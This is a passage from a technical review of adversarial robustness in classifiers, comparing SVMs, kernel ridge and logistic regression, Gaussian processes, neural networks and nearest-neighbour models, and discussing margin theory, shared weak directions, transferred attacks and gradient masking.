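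Once such a network classifies every training point correctly, larger parameters always lower the logistic loss, so training without a penalty never reaches a minimum. Lyu and Li, and separately Ji and Telgarsky, worked out where the parameters go under gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If the loss becomes low enough, θ grows without limit and its direction approaches a stationary point of this problem:

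minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training point.

This is the SVM's problem with no violations allowed, except that a network has replaced the linear score. At a stationary point, the weights of neuron j satisfy

wⱼ = vⱼ · Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ sᵢⱼ xᵢ,

where sᵢⱼ is 1 if the neuron is active on xᵢ and 0 if it is not, with values in between allowed exactly at the threshold. The weight λᵢ is zero unless yᵢN(xᵢ) = 1. Only points on the margin contribute, as in an SVM.

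The logistic loss gives some weight to every point at any finite time, but the weights become very unequal. For a large score s, the slope of the loss is about e^(−s) in size, so a point with a score of 10 gets about 22,000 times as much weight as one with a score of 20. If the parameters grow until both scores have doubled, the ratio is about 485 million. The same happens in logistic regression on separable data if there is no penalty and training never stops. The contrast between a logistic model that depends on every training point and an SVM that depends on only a few therefore depends partly on regularisation and stopping time.

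A network's margin is less informative than an SVM's. Minimising ‖w‖ in a linear SVM moves the boundary away from the training points. In a network, ‖θ‖ measures the size of the parameters, and a network with small parameters can still have a boundary close to its inputs. The stationary point also may not have the widest possible margin.

Convergence can also be extremely slow. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) studied a network with two neurons and two training points, at −1 and 1. Ordinary gradient descent moves the network's boundary towards 0, the most robust position, but for almost every starting point the remaining distance shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(t) after t steps. Halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. A network trained for a normal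 length of time may therefore be far from the limit the theorems describe.

### A linear SVM on perpendicular clusters

The weak direction is easiest to see in a linear model. Suppose the data form k clusters whose means μ₁, …, μₖ are at right angles to one another and all have length √d, where d is the number of features. There is one training point at each mean, and both classes are present. An SVM whose boundary passes through the origin needs the shortest w for which y_q(w·μ_q) is at least 1 at every mean. Because the means are perpendicular, a component of w along one mean does not affect the score at any other. The shortest solution is

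w = (1/d) · Σ_q y_q μ_q.

The squared length of w is k · d/d² = k/d, so the boundary lies 1/‖w‖ = √(d/k) from each mean. Every training point is a support vector with weight 1/d. With d = 10,000, the distances are as follows.

| Clusters, and so support vectors | Distance from each mean to the boundary |
|---|---|
| 2 | 70.7 |
| 4 | 50 |
| 25 | 20 |
| 100 | 10 |

The boundary gets closer as the number of clusters grows because the score depends on all k means, even though any two means stay √(2d) = 141 apart. To attack a positive point, an attacker subtracts a share 1/k of every positive mean and adds the same share of every negative mean. With 100 clusters, each share is 1%. Each of the 100 changes lowers the score by 0.01, so together they bring it from 1 to 0. But the changes are perpendicular, so their combined length is only ten times the length of one.

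SVMs with more support vectors have closer boundaries here, which is the opposite of what we would expect if depending on few training points made an SVM more vulnerable. An SVM with 4 support vectors can withstand perturbations five times as large as one with 100 can.

This relationship depends on how the clusters are arranged and may not hold for other data. Placing ten training points at each mean would not move the boundary, but up to ten times as many points could have non-zero weight. Class balance also matters. If only one of the 100 clusters is positive and the SVM may use an offset, all 100 points are still support vectors, but the boundary is at a distance of about 50 from each mean. The relationship was reversed in the earlier example with 62 training points, where stronger regularisation gave the SVM more support vectors and a boundary farther from the typical input.

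The calculation also doesn't distinguish SVMs from dense models. Ridge regression without an offset, trained on the same k points, gives w = Σ_q y_q μ_q / (d + λ), where λ is the penalty strength. This vector differs from the SVM's only in length, so the two models have the same boundary and the same weak direction.

### Two-layer networks trained on nearly perpendicular points

A network could do much better than a linear model on such data. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, illustrate this with d training points, one on each axis at distance √d from the origin, with half in each class. They compare two networks that each have one neuron per training point and give a score of exactly +1 to every point in one class and −1 to every point in the other.

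| | Network with offsets | Network without offsets |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of neuron j | 2xⱼ/d | xⱼ/d |
| Offset of neuron j | −1 | 0 |
| Sum of squared parameters, d = 10,000 | 20,004 | 10,001 |
| Perturbation that changes the answer, d = 10,000 | At least 50 | 2.8 |

In the network with offsets, each training point activates only its own neuron and is 50 units from activating any other. In the network without offsets, each point sits exactly on the threshold of all the other neurons. Moving a positive point slightly towards the negative points activates 5,000 negative neurons, whose combined output outweighs the single positive neuron's. Margin maximisation favours this fragile network because its parameters are smaller.

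The example shows only a preference between two networks, but Vardi and colleagues also prove a general result. Take m training points of length √d, and let p be the largest absolute dot product between any two of them. Let c be the share of points in the smaller class. If

m ≤ (d + 1) / (3(p + 1)),

then a vector z proportional to Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ changes the answer of every stationary network on every training point, when the attacker subtracts it from positive points and adds it to negative ones. The length of z is at most a constant times √(d/(c²m)). The result holds for any number of neurons and any starting weights. For perpendicular points in 10,000 dimensions, it covers up to 3,333 points.

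Part of the proof shows that all m training points must lie exactly on the margin. These networks therefore depend only on margin points, as SVMs do, but those points make up their whole training set.

A second version of the theorem allows any number of training points and restricts only how many lie on the margin. The same condition applies to those m margin points, and the upper limit on the length of z again shrinks as m grows, so four times as many margin points would halve it. Of all these theorems, this one comes closest to relating the number of support vectors to vulnerability, and like the linear calculation, it associates more support vectors with shorter attacks. But it gives only an upper limit on attack length, and it guarantees success only on the margin points. The case for protection could still be partly right, because z is built from the margin points, so two networks with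 different margin points could have different weak directions.

Vardi and colleagues tested networks of 1,000 neurons on random points with random labels, in 100 to 1,000 dimensions. They used up to d^1.5 training points, about 31,600 in 1,000 dimensions, far more than the theorem covers. To get close to the limit of training, they kept raising the learning rate until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰. At least 92% of the points were then on the margin, defined as having a score within 10% of the lowest. A single perturbation much shorter than √d changed the answer on all of them, and its length hardly differed between networks of 100 and 8,000 neurons. But random labels leave nothing to learn beyond the training set, so these results do not show what happens on new inputs.

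### A weak direction set by the data distribution

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result to new inputs and to training sets larger than the number of features. Their data come from k equally likely clusters with means of length √d. Each input is a cluster mean plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, at most 1, in every feature, and all inputs from a cluster have the same label. If p is now the largest absolute dot product between two means, they require

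k · (p + 4σ√d · ln d + 1) ≤ (d − 4σ√d · ln d + 1) / 10.

The training set must have at least k · (ln d)² points, roughly enough to include every cluster. Its size also has an upper limit, but that limit grows faster than any power of d.

Under these conditions, with high probability over the training set, every stationary network classifies almost all new inputs correctly, but a single vector z, proportional to Σ_q y_q μ_q, changes its classification of almost all of them. The length of z is at most a constant times √(d/(c²k)), where c is the share of clusters in the smaller class. The direction of z depends only on the cluster means and their labels, so two networks share it even if they have different numbers of neurons and no training points in common, regardless of which points are on their margins.

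With perpendicular means and no noise, z also points exactly along the weight vector of the linear SVM in the calculation above. An attacker could therefore train that SVM and use its weight vector to attack every network that the theorem covers. Models with different support vectors can thus share a weak direction. Frei and colleagues did not build attacks on SVMs, so transfer from an SVM is inferred from their theorem. Transfer from a network to the SVM is less certain, because the theorem does not show that a network's input gradient points along z. An attack that follows that gradient could move the input in a different direction.

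Other classifiers can avoid this weakness on the same data. Frei and colleagues construct a network with one neuron per cluster that withstands perturbations of up to √d/8 on almost all inputs, however many clusters there are. They also point out that if the clusters are tight, fooling a nearest-neighbour classifier takes a perturbation of order √d.

The theorem's conditions are demanding. In 10,000 dimensions, with perpendicular means and σ = 0.01, they allow at most 26 clusters, and a typical input is only about 1 unit from its cluster's mean, which has length 100. With σ = 1, that distance is about equal to the mean's length, and even two clusters would need about 1.4 million dimensions. The data must also be almost perfectly separable by a straight boundary, so the theorem doesn't cover tasks that only a curved boundary can solve. It also gives no actual attack size for any particular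 d and k, because the length of z includes an unspecified constant.

### Networks with other weak directions

In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved a similar result for ordinary gradient descent after a finite number of steps, which avoids the problem of slow convergence. They start from very small weights, fix the output weights and assume that the cluster means are exactly perpendicular. Each neuron then ends up pointing along the sum of the cluster means for its class. The decision boundary is therefore nearly that of a linear classifier with weights Σ_q y_q μ_q, and perturbations of order √(d/k) defeat the network on almost every input. Small changes to the training task can remove the shared direction.

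When Li and colleagues labeled each training point with its cluster instead of its class, gradient descent learned each cluster mean separately. The resulting network, then used only to predict one of the two classes, withstood perturbations of order √d. Both results need at least on the order of k¹⁰ features and k⁷ training points, so they apply only to very high-dimensional data. But the researchers saw the same pattern on real images when they trained ResNet18, an image network, to tell odd digits from even ones in MNIST and to separate two groups of five classes in CIFAR-10. On both tasks, a network trained on all ten labels was more robust than one trained on two. The researchers tested only white-box attacks, so it is unknown whether the extra labels also reduce the transfer of attacks from SVMs.

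The network's activation function also matters. *Feature Averaging* settles, for its own setting, a conjecture from *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) that ReLU networks learn such averages. The earlier paper also showed that with a polynomial version of the ReLU, neurons tend to align with individual clusters instead, which makes the network robust on similar data. A linear SVM and a polynomial ReLU network trained on the same points could therefore have different weak directions.

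*Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) describes the training process more precisely than earlier work but does not extend the result to realistic data. It gives a complete account of gradient flow from small starting weights when all training points are perpendicular to each other, and leaves clusters with perpendicular centres to future work.

Even on three training points, a network can be immune to an SVM's direction. Charles and colleagues use positive points at (−1, 1) and (1, 1) and a negative point at (0, −1). The widest-margin SVM has a horizontal boundary, so its attack moves the negative point straight up. Now take a network with the score

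max(0, x₁ − 0.5) + max(0, −x₁ − 0.5),

which answers "positive" when this score is above zero. It also classifies all three points correctly, but its negative region is a vertical strip between x₁ = −0.5 and x₁ = 0.5. Moving the negative point straight up never takes it out of the strip, however large the perturbation.

The direction from the negative point to (1, 1), in contrast, works against both models. Charles and colleagues prove more generally that an input assigned to the negative class changes class if it moves far enough in the direction from a negative training point to a positive one. The proof requires that the model fits the training data and that its negative region is convex, meaning that the region contains the straight line between any two of its points. If any input could move forever in this direction without leaving the region, the negative training point could too. But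 it would then pass through the positive point, which lies outside the region. Linear classifiers have a convex negative region, and so do two-layer ReLU networks whose output weights are all non-negative. The proof does not limit how large the perturbation must be, and networks with output weights of both signs, like those that Frei and colleagues study, need not have a convex region for either class.

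### Shared directions in digit images

The difference between the average inputs of the two classes is another candidate for a shared weak direction. Tramèr and colleagues define it as

δ = ½ (average positive input − average negative input),

and attack by moving an input along δ towards the other class. With perpendicular clusters divided equally between the classes, δ is (1/k) · Σ_q y_q μ_q, exactly the perturbation that reached the SVM's boundary. On real data, anyone with samples from both classes can compute it without training a surrogate.

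Their theorem covers models of the form f(x) = w·φ(x) + b, in which φ turns the input into another set of features. A neural network has this form if φ stands for all its layers except the last, and a kernel SVM has it if φ is the mapping behind the kernel. Let δ_φ be the difference between the class averages after this mapping, and Δ the cosine of the angle between w and δ_φ. The change that the attack makes to the mapped input has a part along δ_φ, of size α relative to δ_φ, and a perpendicular part of relative size |β|. The attack then fools the model with a probability above zero if Δ is much larger than the model's error rate and

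average of (−yα) ≥ 1 + ((1 − Δ)/Δ) · average of |β|.

The condition requires w to point roughly along the difference in averages and φ to preserve the direction of the attack well enough. For a linear model, φ changes nothing, so β is zero and the attack only has to be long enough. The number of training points with non-zero weight does not appear in the condition. Because the condition guarantees only that the effect is above zero, Tramèr and colleagues also measured the effect. They trained four models to distinguish 3s from 7s in MNIST and moved each test image by an L2 distance of 4.

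| Model | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on shifted images | Δ | Does φ meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 | Yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 | Yes |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 | Yes |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 | No |

The convolutional network's final weights aligned best with the difference in averages, but it was the hardest to fool because its earlier layers did not preserve the attack's direction. On Android malware data, changing fewer than 10 of 1,000 features in the same way lowered accuracy from more than 94% to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a network.

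Two models can share a weakness without sharing their single weakest direction, because a fragile model has many weak directions. Tramèr and colleagues prove that up to 1/a² mutually perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of a with the gradient. If a linear model's boundary is 1 unit away and a perturbation can be up to 5 units long, a cosine of 0.2 is enough to reach the boundary, and up to 25 perpendicular directions can have that cosine. With the same limit of 5, Tramèr and colleagues tested two fully connected MNIST networks and found an average of 44 perpendicular directions that fooled the source model, 25 of which also fooled the target. Between two convolutional networks, the figures were only 15 and 2.

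The measurements of distance between models' boundaries did include an SVM. Along the line from an MNIST image to the nearest image of another class, a logistic regression's boundary was about 4 units from the image on average, and the boundaries of the SVM and the neural network were less than 1 unit from that boundary. The SVM therefore separated the digits in nearly the same places as the logistic regression and the neural network, which learn from all their data.

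The earlier experiments gave different results on how well attacks from linear SVMs work against networks. These attacks did little harm in the tests by Charles and colleagues, but those from a strongly regularised SVM were among the most effective in the tests by Demontis and colleagues, whose targets included networks. The strength of regularisation could explain the difference, but Charles and colleagues do not report it for their SVMs. The tasks also differed. One experiment used all ten digits and the other used only two.

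Tramèr and colleagues also built a dataset on which two models are accurate and vulnerable to attack but do not share adversarial examples. They began with linear and quadratic models that distinguish 3s from 7s. Attacks with an L2 length of 4 transferred between these models more than 60% of the time. They then altered two central pixels in every image, allowing negative values, so that the pixels had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. Neither pixel identified the digit by itself, so the linear model could not use the pattern and still relied on the digit's shape. The quadratic model could multiply the two pixels, and the sign of the product identified the digit perfectly.

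After retraining, ordinary gradient attacks still fooled the linear model but not the quadratic one, while changing the sign pattern of the central pixels fooled only the quadratic model. An attacker had to combine the two perturbations to fool both. A linear SVM and an SVM with a quadratic kernel could differ in the same way, since the kernel gives the model products of pixels. Their weak directions would differ because of the kernel, even if both SVMs had the same support vectors.

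## Comparing sparse and dense models that share a kernel

The kernel can change the directions in which a model is vulnerable, so a test of whether point-sparsity itself matters has to keep the kernel fixed. Kernel ridge regression and kernel logistic regression allow such a test because, with the same kernel and penalty, they differ from an SVM only in the loss. If depending on few training points made a model more or less vulnerable, the same attacks should affect the SVM differently from both dense models.

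### When the loss makes no difference

The comparison can fail if the length scale is too short. Suppose a Gaussian kernel is so narrow that the similarity between any two different training points is practically zero, and both classes have the same number of points. The score at a training point then depends only on that point's own weight α, so training solves the same small problem for every point: minimise

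½α² + C · loss(α).

Within each model, every training point gets the same weight. With C = 1, that weight is 1 for the hinge loss, 0.67 for squared error and 0.40 for the logistic loss. All three scores are multiples of Σᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ), so the models have the same boundary. The SVM isn't point-sparse either, because every training point is a support vector.

At longer length scales, the kernel functions centered on the training points overlap, and the SVM can give some points zero weight. The length scale therefore affects how many points an SVM depends on. Because it also affects how the model responds to attacks, an experiment that lets the length scale differ between an SVM and a dense model can't show that a difference in robustness is due to the number of support vectors.

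### Three kernel machines on images

Yadav and colleagues trained SVMs, ridge regressions and logistic regressions with Gaussian and Laplacian kernels. The Laplacian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖/σ), has a sharp peak at each training point and falls more slowly at long range than the Gaussian. Their main datasets were FashionMNIST (ten kinds of clothing), KMNIST (ten cursive Japanese characters) and QMNIST (a reconstruction of MNIST).

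Each model was attacked with full knowledge of it, using 100 steps of PGD and a version called AutoPGD that adjusts its own step size, and the lower of the two accuracies was taken. On KMNIST, with each pixel changed by at most 40/255, the Gaussian logistic regression kept an accuracy of 73.4%, the SVM 16.2% and the ridge regression 12.5%. The SVM was therefore within 4 points of the ridge regression, a dense model. The logistic and ridge regressions both give weight to nearly every training point, so that property can't explain the 61-point gap between them.

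The SVM's figure is uncertain because an appendix to the paper lists 3.89% for the Gaussian SVM under PGD on the same dataset and budget, without explaining the difference. At 3.89%, the SVM would be about 9 points below ridge regression but still much closer to it than to logistic regression.

With the Laplacian kernel, the large gap on KMNIST disappears. The table shows accuracy under PGD.

| Dataset and budget | Ridge regression | Logistic regression | SVM |
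|---|---|---|---|
| KMNIST, no attack | 92.6% | 92.3% | 90.5% |
| KMNIST, 8/255 | 86.7% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| KMNIST, 20/255 | 69.5% | 62.6% | 60.4% |
| KMNIST, 40/255 | 13.5% | 12.5% | 11.4% |
| FashionMNIST, no attack | 90.3% | 88.2% | 90.0% |
| FashionMNIST, 8/255 | 66.3% | 73.0% | 69.1% |
| FashionMNIST, 20/255 | 30.4% | 48.2% | 34.8% |
| FashionMNIST, 40/255 | 3.2% | 30.6% | 4.5% |

On KMNIST the SVM was slightly less robust than both dense models, but it was also about 2 points less accurate before the attack. On FashionMNIST its robustness fell between theirs, and at the larger budgets it was much closer to that of ridge regression. On both datasets, the SVM's robustness was fairly close to that of at least one dense model.

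Logistic regression's robustness on FashionMNIST came with lower clean accuracy. The Gaussian version scored 87.0% on clean images and 72.3% at 8/255, while the Gaussian SVM scored 89.6% and 50.7%. The way Yadav and colleagues trained logistic regression may partly explain this. They tuned the length scale for all three models, along with the regularisation strength for ridge regression and the SVM, but the learning rate for logistic regression. Gradient descent that starts from zero gives every training point in a class the same weight on its first step. If training stops soon afterwards, the model mostly compares an input's total similarity to each class, which would make it smoother and less accurate than a fully fitted one.

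The three models may also have had different length scales, because Yadav and colleagues chose the version of each that was most accurate on clean validation images. They searched length scales from 0.5 to 4 for logistic regression and from 0.05 to 6 for the other two.

Even the contrast in point-sparsity is uncertain, because the paper does not give the number of support vectors. The ten-class SVM consisted of 45 two-class SVMs, one for each pair of classes, so each training image was used to train nine of them. If an image had a 10% chance of being a support vector in each of the nine, and these chances were independent, it would have a 61% chance of being a support vector in at least one. The chances are not really independent, but a ten-class SVM can depend on a much larger share of its training data than any of its two-class SVMs does of its own.

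Two dense models with the same loss and length scale can still differ widely in accuracy. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, a Gaussian ridge regression with a length scale of 0.05 had an accuracy of 62.6% on clean images and 34.4% under attack at 8/255. Yadav and colleagues then used a recursive feature machine, which repeatedly refits the model and changes the kernel's measure of distance to emphasise the input directions that affect the score most. This raised clean accuracy to 82.5% but lowered accuracy under attack to 21.3%.

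None of these attacks came from another model. But if the white-box attacks on the KMNIST logistic regression found every perturbation that works, no transferred attack could raise its error rate above 26.6%. The corresponding limits for the SVM and ridge regression are above 80%, so their error rates under transferred attacks could differ widely.

### Attacks transferred to Gaussian processes and SVMs

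In *How Wrong Am I?*, Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017) transferred attacks to both kinds of model. They trained a Gaussian process classifier, a Gaussian-kernel SVM, a linear SVM and several neural networks on four two-class tasks: telling 3s from 8s in MNIST, telling 1s from 9s in MNIST, detecting malicious PDF files, and detecting spam.

Two of their surrogates are useful here: an ordinary network with two hidden layers, and a network trained to imitate a Gaussian process model that compresses each image to six numbers. The table shows the share of examples each target still classified correctly after a one-step attack limited to ε per pixel, so a higher figure means fewer attacks transferred.

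| Task | Surrogate | ε | Gaussian process | Gaussian-kernel SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or 8 | Ordinary network | 0.2 | 89.1% | 68.0% |
| 3 or 8 | Ordinary network | 0.3 | 64.7% | 37.8% |
| 3 or 8 | Imitation network | 0.2 | 91.3% | 93.8% |
| 3 or 8 | Imitation network | 0.3 | 66.4% | 88.2% |
| 1 or 9 | Ordinary network | 0.2 | 93.2% | 83.6% |
| 1 or 9 | Ordinary network | 0.3 | 54.3% | 45.1% |
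| 1 or 9 | Imitation network | 0.2 | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| 1 or 9 | Imitation network | 0.3 | 98.0% | 96.2% |

Attacks from the ordinary network damaged the SVM more than the dense model on both tasks. For 3s and 8s, attacks from the imitation network damaged the dense model more. This reversal fits the gradient-based explanation better than a fixed advantage for sparse or dense models, because gradient alignment depends on the surrogate as well as the target, while a fixed advantage would stay the same whichever surrogate was used.

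Changing the kernel affected accuracy about as much as changing the type of model. The linear SVM classified 47.5% of examples correctly against the ordinary network's attack on 3s and 8s at ε = 0.2. This was about 20 points below the Gaussian-kernel SVM, which was about 21 points below the Gaussian process.

This isn't a clean comparison of sparse and dense models, because Grosse and colleagues trained their SVMs with the squared hinge loss, which can make nearly every training point a support vector, and did not report how many support vectors the SVMs had.

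The length scales probably also differed a great deal. Grosse and colleagues set the SVM's kernel to exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), with γ equal to 1 divided by the number of features. This is the same Gaussian kernel as before, with γ = 1/(2σ²), so the length scale was about 20 for images of 784 pixels. Two images with pixels between 0 and 1 can be at most 28 apart, so the similarity between any two images was at least 0.37. The Gaussian process learned its length scale from the data, and its scores on 3s and 8s suggest a much shorter one.

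The other two tasks, spam and PDF files, add little to the comparison. Grosse and colleagues left the Gaussian-kernel SVM out of the spam task because it was not accurate enough. With a network surrogate and ε = 0.01, the linear SVM still classified 80.0% of the spam data correctly and the Gaussian process 67.0%, but at ε = 0.1 both were at about 7%. On the PDF files, the Gaussian process usually stayed above 95%, but 92.5% of the files were harmless, so a model that called every file harmless would have scored nearly as well.

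### Changing only the length scale

Grosse, Smith and Backes (2018) later showed how the length scale affects a dense model in *Killing Four Birds with one Gaussian Process*. They trained pairs of Gaussian process classifiers, one with a short length scale and one with a long one, on eight tasks, including spam, malware and digits. In distinguishing 3s from 8s, the classifier with a length scale of 1 was 93.4% accurate, and the one with a length scale of 8 was 97.1% accurate. They attacked both classifiers in each pair with adversarial examples built on neural networks, linear SVMs and a substitute Gaussian process.

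They expected the model with the long length scale to be safer because its score changes more gradually, so changing the score's sign should take a larger perturbation. That model was more robust to optimised attacks, such as one that searches for the smallest L2 perturbation, but the model with the short length scale was more robust to one-step attacks that change every feature. They conclude that changing how sharply the score curves only changes which attacks work.

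Their explanation uses a two-dimensional example. A model with a long length scale remains confident far from its training data, so a single large step can move an input far into the other class's region. With a short length scale, the same step may move the input to where the model is uncertain. But the boundary is also more uneven, and an optimised attack can find a place where it passes close to the input.

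Accuracy can be misleading when a classifier gives many inputs a score of zero. On one set of Android apps, the classifier with the short length scale had an accuracy of 94%. When Grosse and colleagues let it reject inputs with a score of zero, its accuracy fell to 54.4%. It had been right about roughly 40% of the apps only because a score of zero counted as the more common class. An attack that pushes such an input even farther from the training data doesn't change its classification, which could look like robustness.

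A model with a very short length scale can be secure but unable to generalise. The same paper considers a Gaussian process whose training points have no similarity to one another, and which rejects every input outside a fixed radius around them. If all inputs within that radius of a training point belong to its class, no adversarial example exists, but the model has learned nothing about any other input. Grosse and colleagues prove that it can generalise only by classifying inputs outside those regions.

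Yadav and colleagues also varied the length scale of ridge regression while keeping its penalty fixed. With a Laplacian kernel, shorter length scales generally gave lower clean accuracy and higher accuracy under strong attacks. With a Gaussian kernel, the pattern was less regular and depended on the dataset. When they compared kernels of different smoothness, the smoother ones were less robust on SVHN, KMNIST and QMNIST, with no clear pattern on FashionMNIST. All of these models were dense, so the number of support vectors did not cause the differences. An SVM and a ridge regression with different length scales could therefore differ in robustness because of the length scales rather than sparsity.

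### Flat regions and misleading gradients

Short length scales can also make a model look more robust than it is. Consider one support vector with unit weight and a Gaussian kernel. At a distance r, the size of its contribution to the input gradient is

2γr · exp(−γr²).

At a distance of 3, the kernel's gradient has a magnitude of about 0.24 for γ = 0.1 but 0.0007 for γ = 1. An attack that takes steps in proportion to the gradient would move over 300 times more slowly when γ = 1, and might stop before it reached the boundary. A transferred attack gets its direction from the surrogate, so it doesn't need the target's gradient.

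Many attacks avoid this problem by using only the sign of the gradient or by rescaling each step, but they can still go in the wrong direction. Suppose a model has two training points on a line, a positive one at 1 and a negative one at 4. The SVM gives them equal weights and puts the boundary halfway between them, at 2.5. Ridge regression and logistic regression give the same boundary.

An attacker starts from the input 0, which all three models classify as positive, and wants to lower the score. With γ = 0.05, the score falls towards the right, so the attacker moves right and crosses the boundary at 2.5. With γ = 1, the negative point is too far away to have a noticeable effect, and the score falls fastest towards the left, away from the positive point. If the attacker keeps moving left, the score approaches zero but never becomes negative. The gradient at the starting point changes direction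 at γ = 0.092.

The true distance to the boundary is 2.5 at both values of γ. An attack using a surrogate with a longer length scale would move the input to the right and make either model misclassify it. The white-box attack fails because of the kernel, and it fails equally against the SVM and the dense models.

Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, found this effect in SVMs trained on real data. They derived the value of γ at which a gradient component changes sign and tested how often gradient descent could fool Gaussian-kernel SVMs within 30 steps. The table shows their results for turning 3s into 4s in MNIST. The last column is the share of support vectors that had one from the other class within 2/√γ, the distance at which the kernel has fallen to about 2% of its maximum.

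| γ | Accuracy without attack | Attack success | Support vectors with an opposing one nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.025 | 99.7% | 94.5% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 53.4% | 61.7% |
| 0.125 | 99.5% | 14.8% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 5.3% | 0.1% |

Less smooth kernels resisted the attack, with no loss of accuracy on this task. The attack's success rate fell sharply once the support vectors of the two classes were too far apart for the kernel to connect them. Han and Rubinstein conclude that well-separated support vectors make a model more secure. Their measure concerns the distance between support vectors relative to the length scale, not the number of support vectors.

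A better attack removed most of this resistance in SVMs that classify all ten digits. In these models, gradient descent can lower the scores of the correct digit and its closest rival together, so the correct digit still scores highest. Han and Rubinstein instead followed the gradient of the ratio between the two scores. For SVMs with γ = 0.5, this raised the success rate from about 24% to 100%, with changes to the images of about the same total size. The attack was less effective when the rival's score was negative. On USPS, another set of handwritten digits, it succeeded 71.2% of the time, compared with 38.2% for gradient descent. It can't be used on two-class models, so it doesn't show how much of the resistance in the table is real.

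The 2017 results for Gaussian processes give a similar reason for caution. Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues attacked their Gaussian process with its own gradient and with examples from other models. The table compares the share of examples it still classified correctly when the one-step attack used its own gradient and when it used the ordinary network's gradient.

| Task | Average size of the score without attack | ε | Own gradient | Network's gradient |
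|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or 8 | 0.000000012 | 0.2 | 95.8% | 89.1% |
| 3 or 8 | 0.000000012 | 0.3 | 84.2% | 64.7% |
| 1 or 9 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 51.0% | 93.2% |

The white-box attack was much stronger than the transferred attack for 1s and 9s, as expected, but the transferred attack did more damage at the same ε for 3s and 8s, which is a sign of gradient masking. The scores for 3s and 8s were also so close to zero that most images must have been in nearly flat regions, where the nearest training points dominate the gradient. Since the Gaussian process is a dense model, this kind of masking is not limited to SVMs.

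Besides masking, the size of the perturbations may help explain the heavy damage at large budgets. At ε = 0.4, the Gaussian process classified about half of the 3s and 8s correctly whether the attack came from its own gradient, the ordinary network or the imitation network. A model that gave every image the same label would do about as well. The perturbations may have moved the images so far from the training data that the direction of the perturbations no longer mattered.

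### Checks for masking in the 2026 comparison

Flat regions could also have affected the comparison by Yadav and colleagues, because their main attacks relied on each model's gradients. They checked for masking with SPSA, a black-box attack that shifts every pixel up or down at random by a tiny amount, measures the change in the loss, and averages several measurements to estimate the gradient.

SPSA was weaker than PGD against all three kernel machines, so Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models did not mask their gradients. The comparison revealed one clear case of masking, in a random feature classifier, which approximates a kernel machine with a fixed number of random features. With a Laplacian kernel, this classifier seemed very robust on KMNIST, with 81.1% accuracy under PGD at 20/255, but SPSA reduced its accuracy to 8.6%.

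However, the check may have been too weak to rule out milder masking. On KMNIST at 40/255, the Gaussian SVM had an accuracy of 58.9% under SPSA but only 3.9% under PGD. SPSA therefore failed on more than half of the images even though PGD had found successful perturbations for them. It could also have missed perturbations that PGD did not find.

One reason for its weakness is the number of measurements. Yadav and colleagues averaged 16 random shifts for most models and 32 for logistic regression. In 784 dimensions, an average of m random measurements has a typical cosine with the true gradient of about

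√(m / (m + 783)),

or 0.14 for 16 measurements and 0.20 for 32. Each estimate is then roughly 80 degrees away from the gradient. Errors partly cancel over many steps, but the attack remains much less efficient than one that knows the gradient.

SPSA shifted each pixel by between 0.0001 and 0.001, so it measured the slope very close to the current image. Shifts this small can smooth over very fine irregularities, which may be why SPSA worked on the random feature classifier. In a broad flat region, or one where the slope leads away from the boundary, it would have the same trouble as PGD. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed for neural networks could overstate the robustness of kernel machines, but they think this unlikely because kernel machines should have smooth loss surfaces.

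Attacks built on a surrogate model would be a useful additional check, because they can succeed more often than direct attacks. Han and Rubinstein trained five Gaussian-kernel SVMs with γ = 0.5 on separate sets of 10,000 MNIST images. When they used the ratio method to build attacks on one SVM and tested them on another, 65% to 72% succeeded. Plain gradient descent with full knowledge of the target fooled the same kind of SVM on only about 24% of images, although it was allowed 30 steps and the ratio method only 15.

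Those rates are somewhat inflated because Han and Rubinstein counted an attack as successful if the target made a mistake at any of the 15 steps. Linear SVMs had similar rates, from 54% to 71%, well above the roughly 40% that Han and Rubinstein attribute to the 2016 experiments by Papernot and colleagues. Most attacks transferred between these SVMs even though their support vectors differed. Running the same attacks on ridge regressions with the same kernel and length scale would show whether a dense model is less vulnerable.

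## Nearest neighbours and the choice of which points to keep

An SVM and ridge regression differ in their loss as well as in how many training points they depend on. With a nearest-neighbour classifier, an experimenter can vary the dependence on training points directly, by deleting some points or by changing k, the number of neighbours that vote on each input. Such experiments give better evidence about whether dependence on few points causes vulnerability to transferred attacks than comparisons between different kinds of model do.

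A nearest-neighbour classifier keeps many training points but uses only k of them to classify each input. A Gaussian-kernel SVM can keep far fewer points, but all of them contribute to every score.

A nearest-neighbour classifier can also store points that it doesn't need. In the earlier example with negative points at −3 and −1 and positive points at 1 and 4, a classifier with one neighbour puts its boundary at 0, like the SVM. Deleting the outer two points changes no prediction, because inputs that were nearest to −3 or 4 are now nearest to −1 or 1, which have the same labels. The smaller model stores half as many points, and every attack has the same effect on it as on the original.

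*Discriminative Learning of the Prototype Set for Nearest Neighbor Classification* (2015) describes two ways to shrink a training set. Condensation discards points far from the class borders without changing the boundary. Editing removes or relocates noisy points near the borders to smooth the boundary. SVM training resembles condensation because it gives zero weight to points well beyond the margin. The deletion methods tested against adversarial examples resemble editing and remove many of the points an SVM would rely on.

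### One stray point

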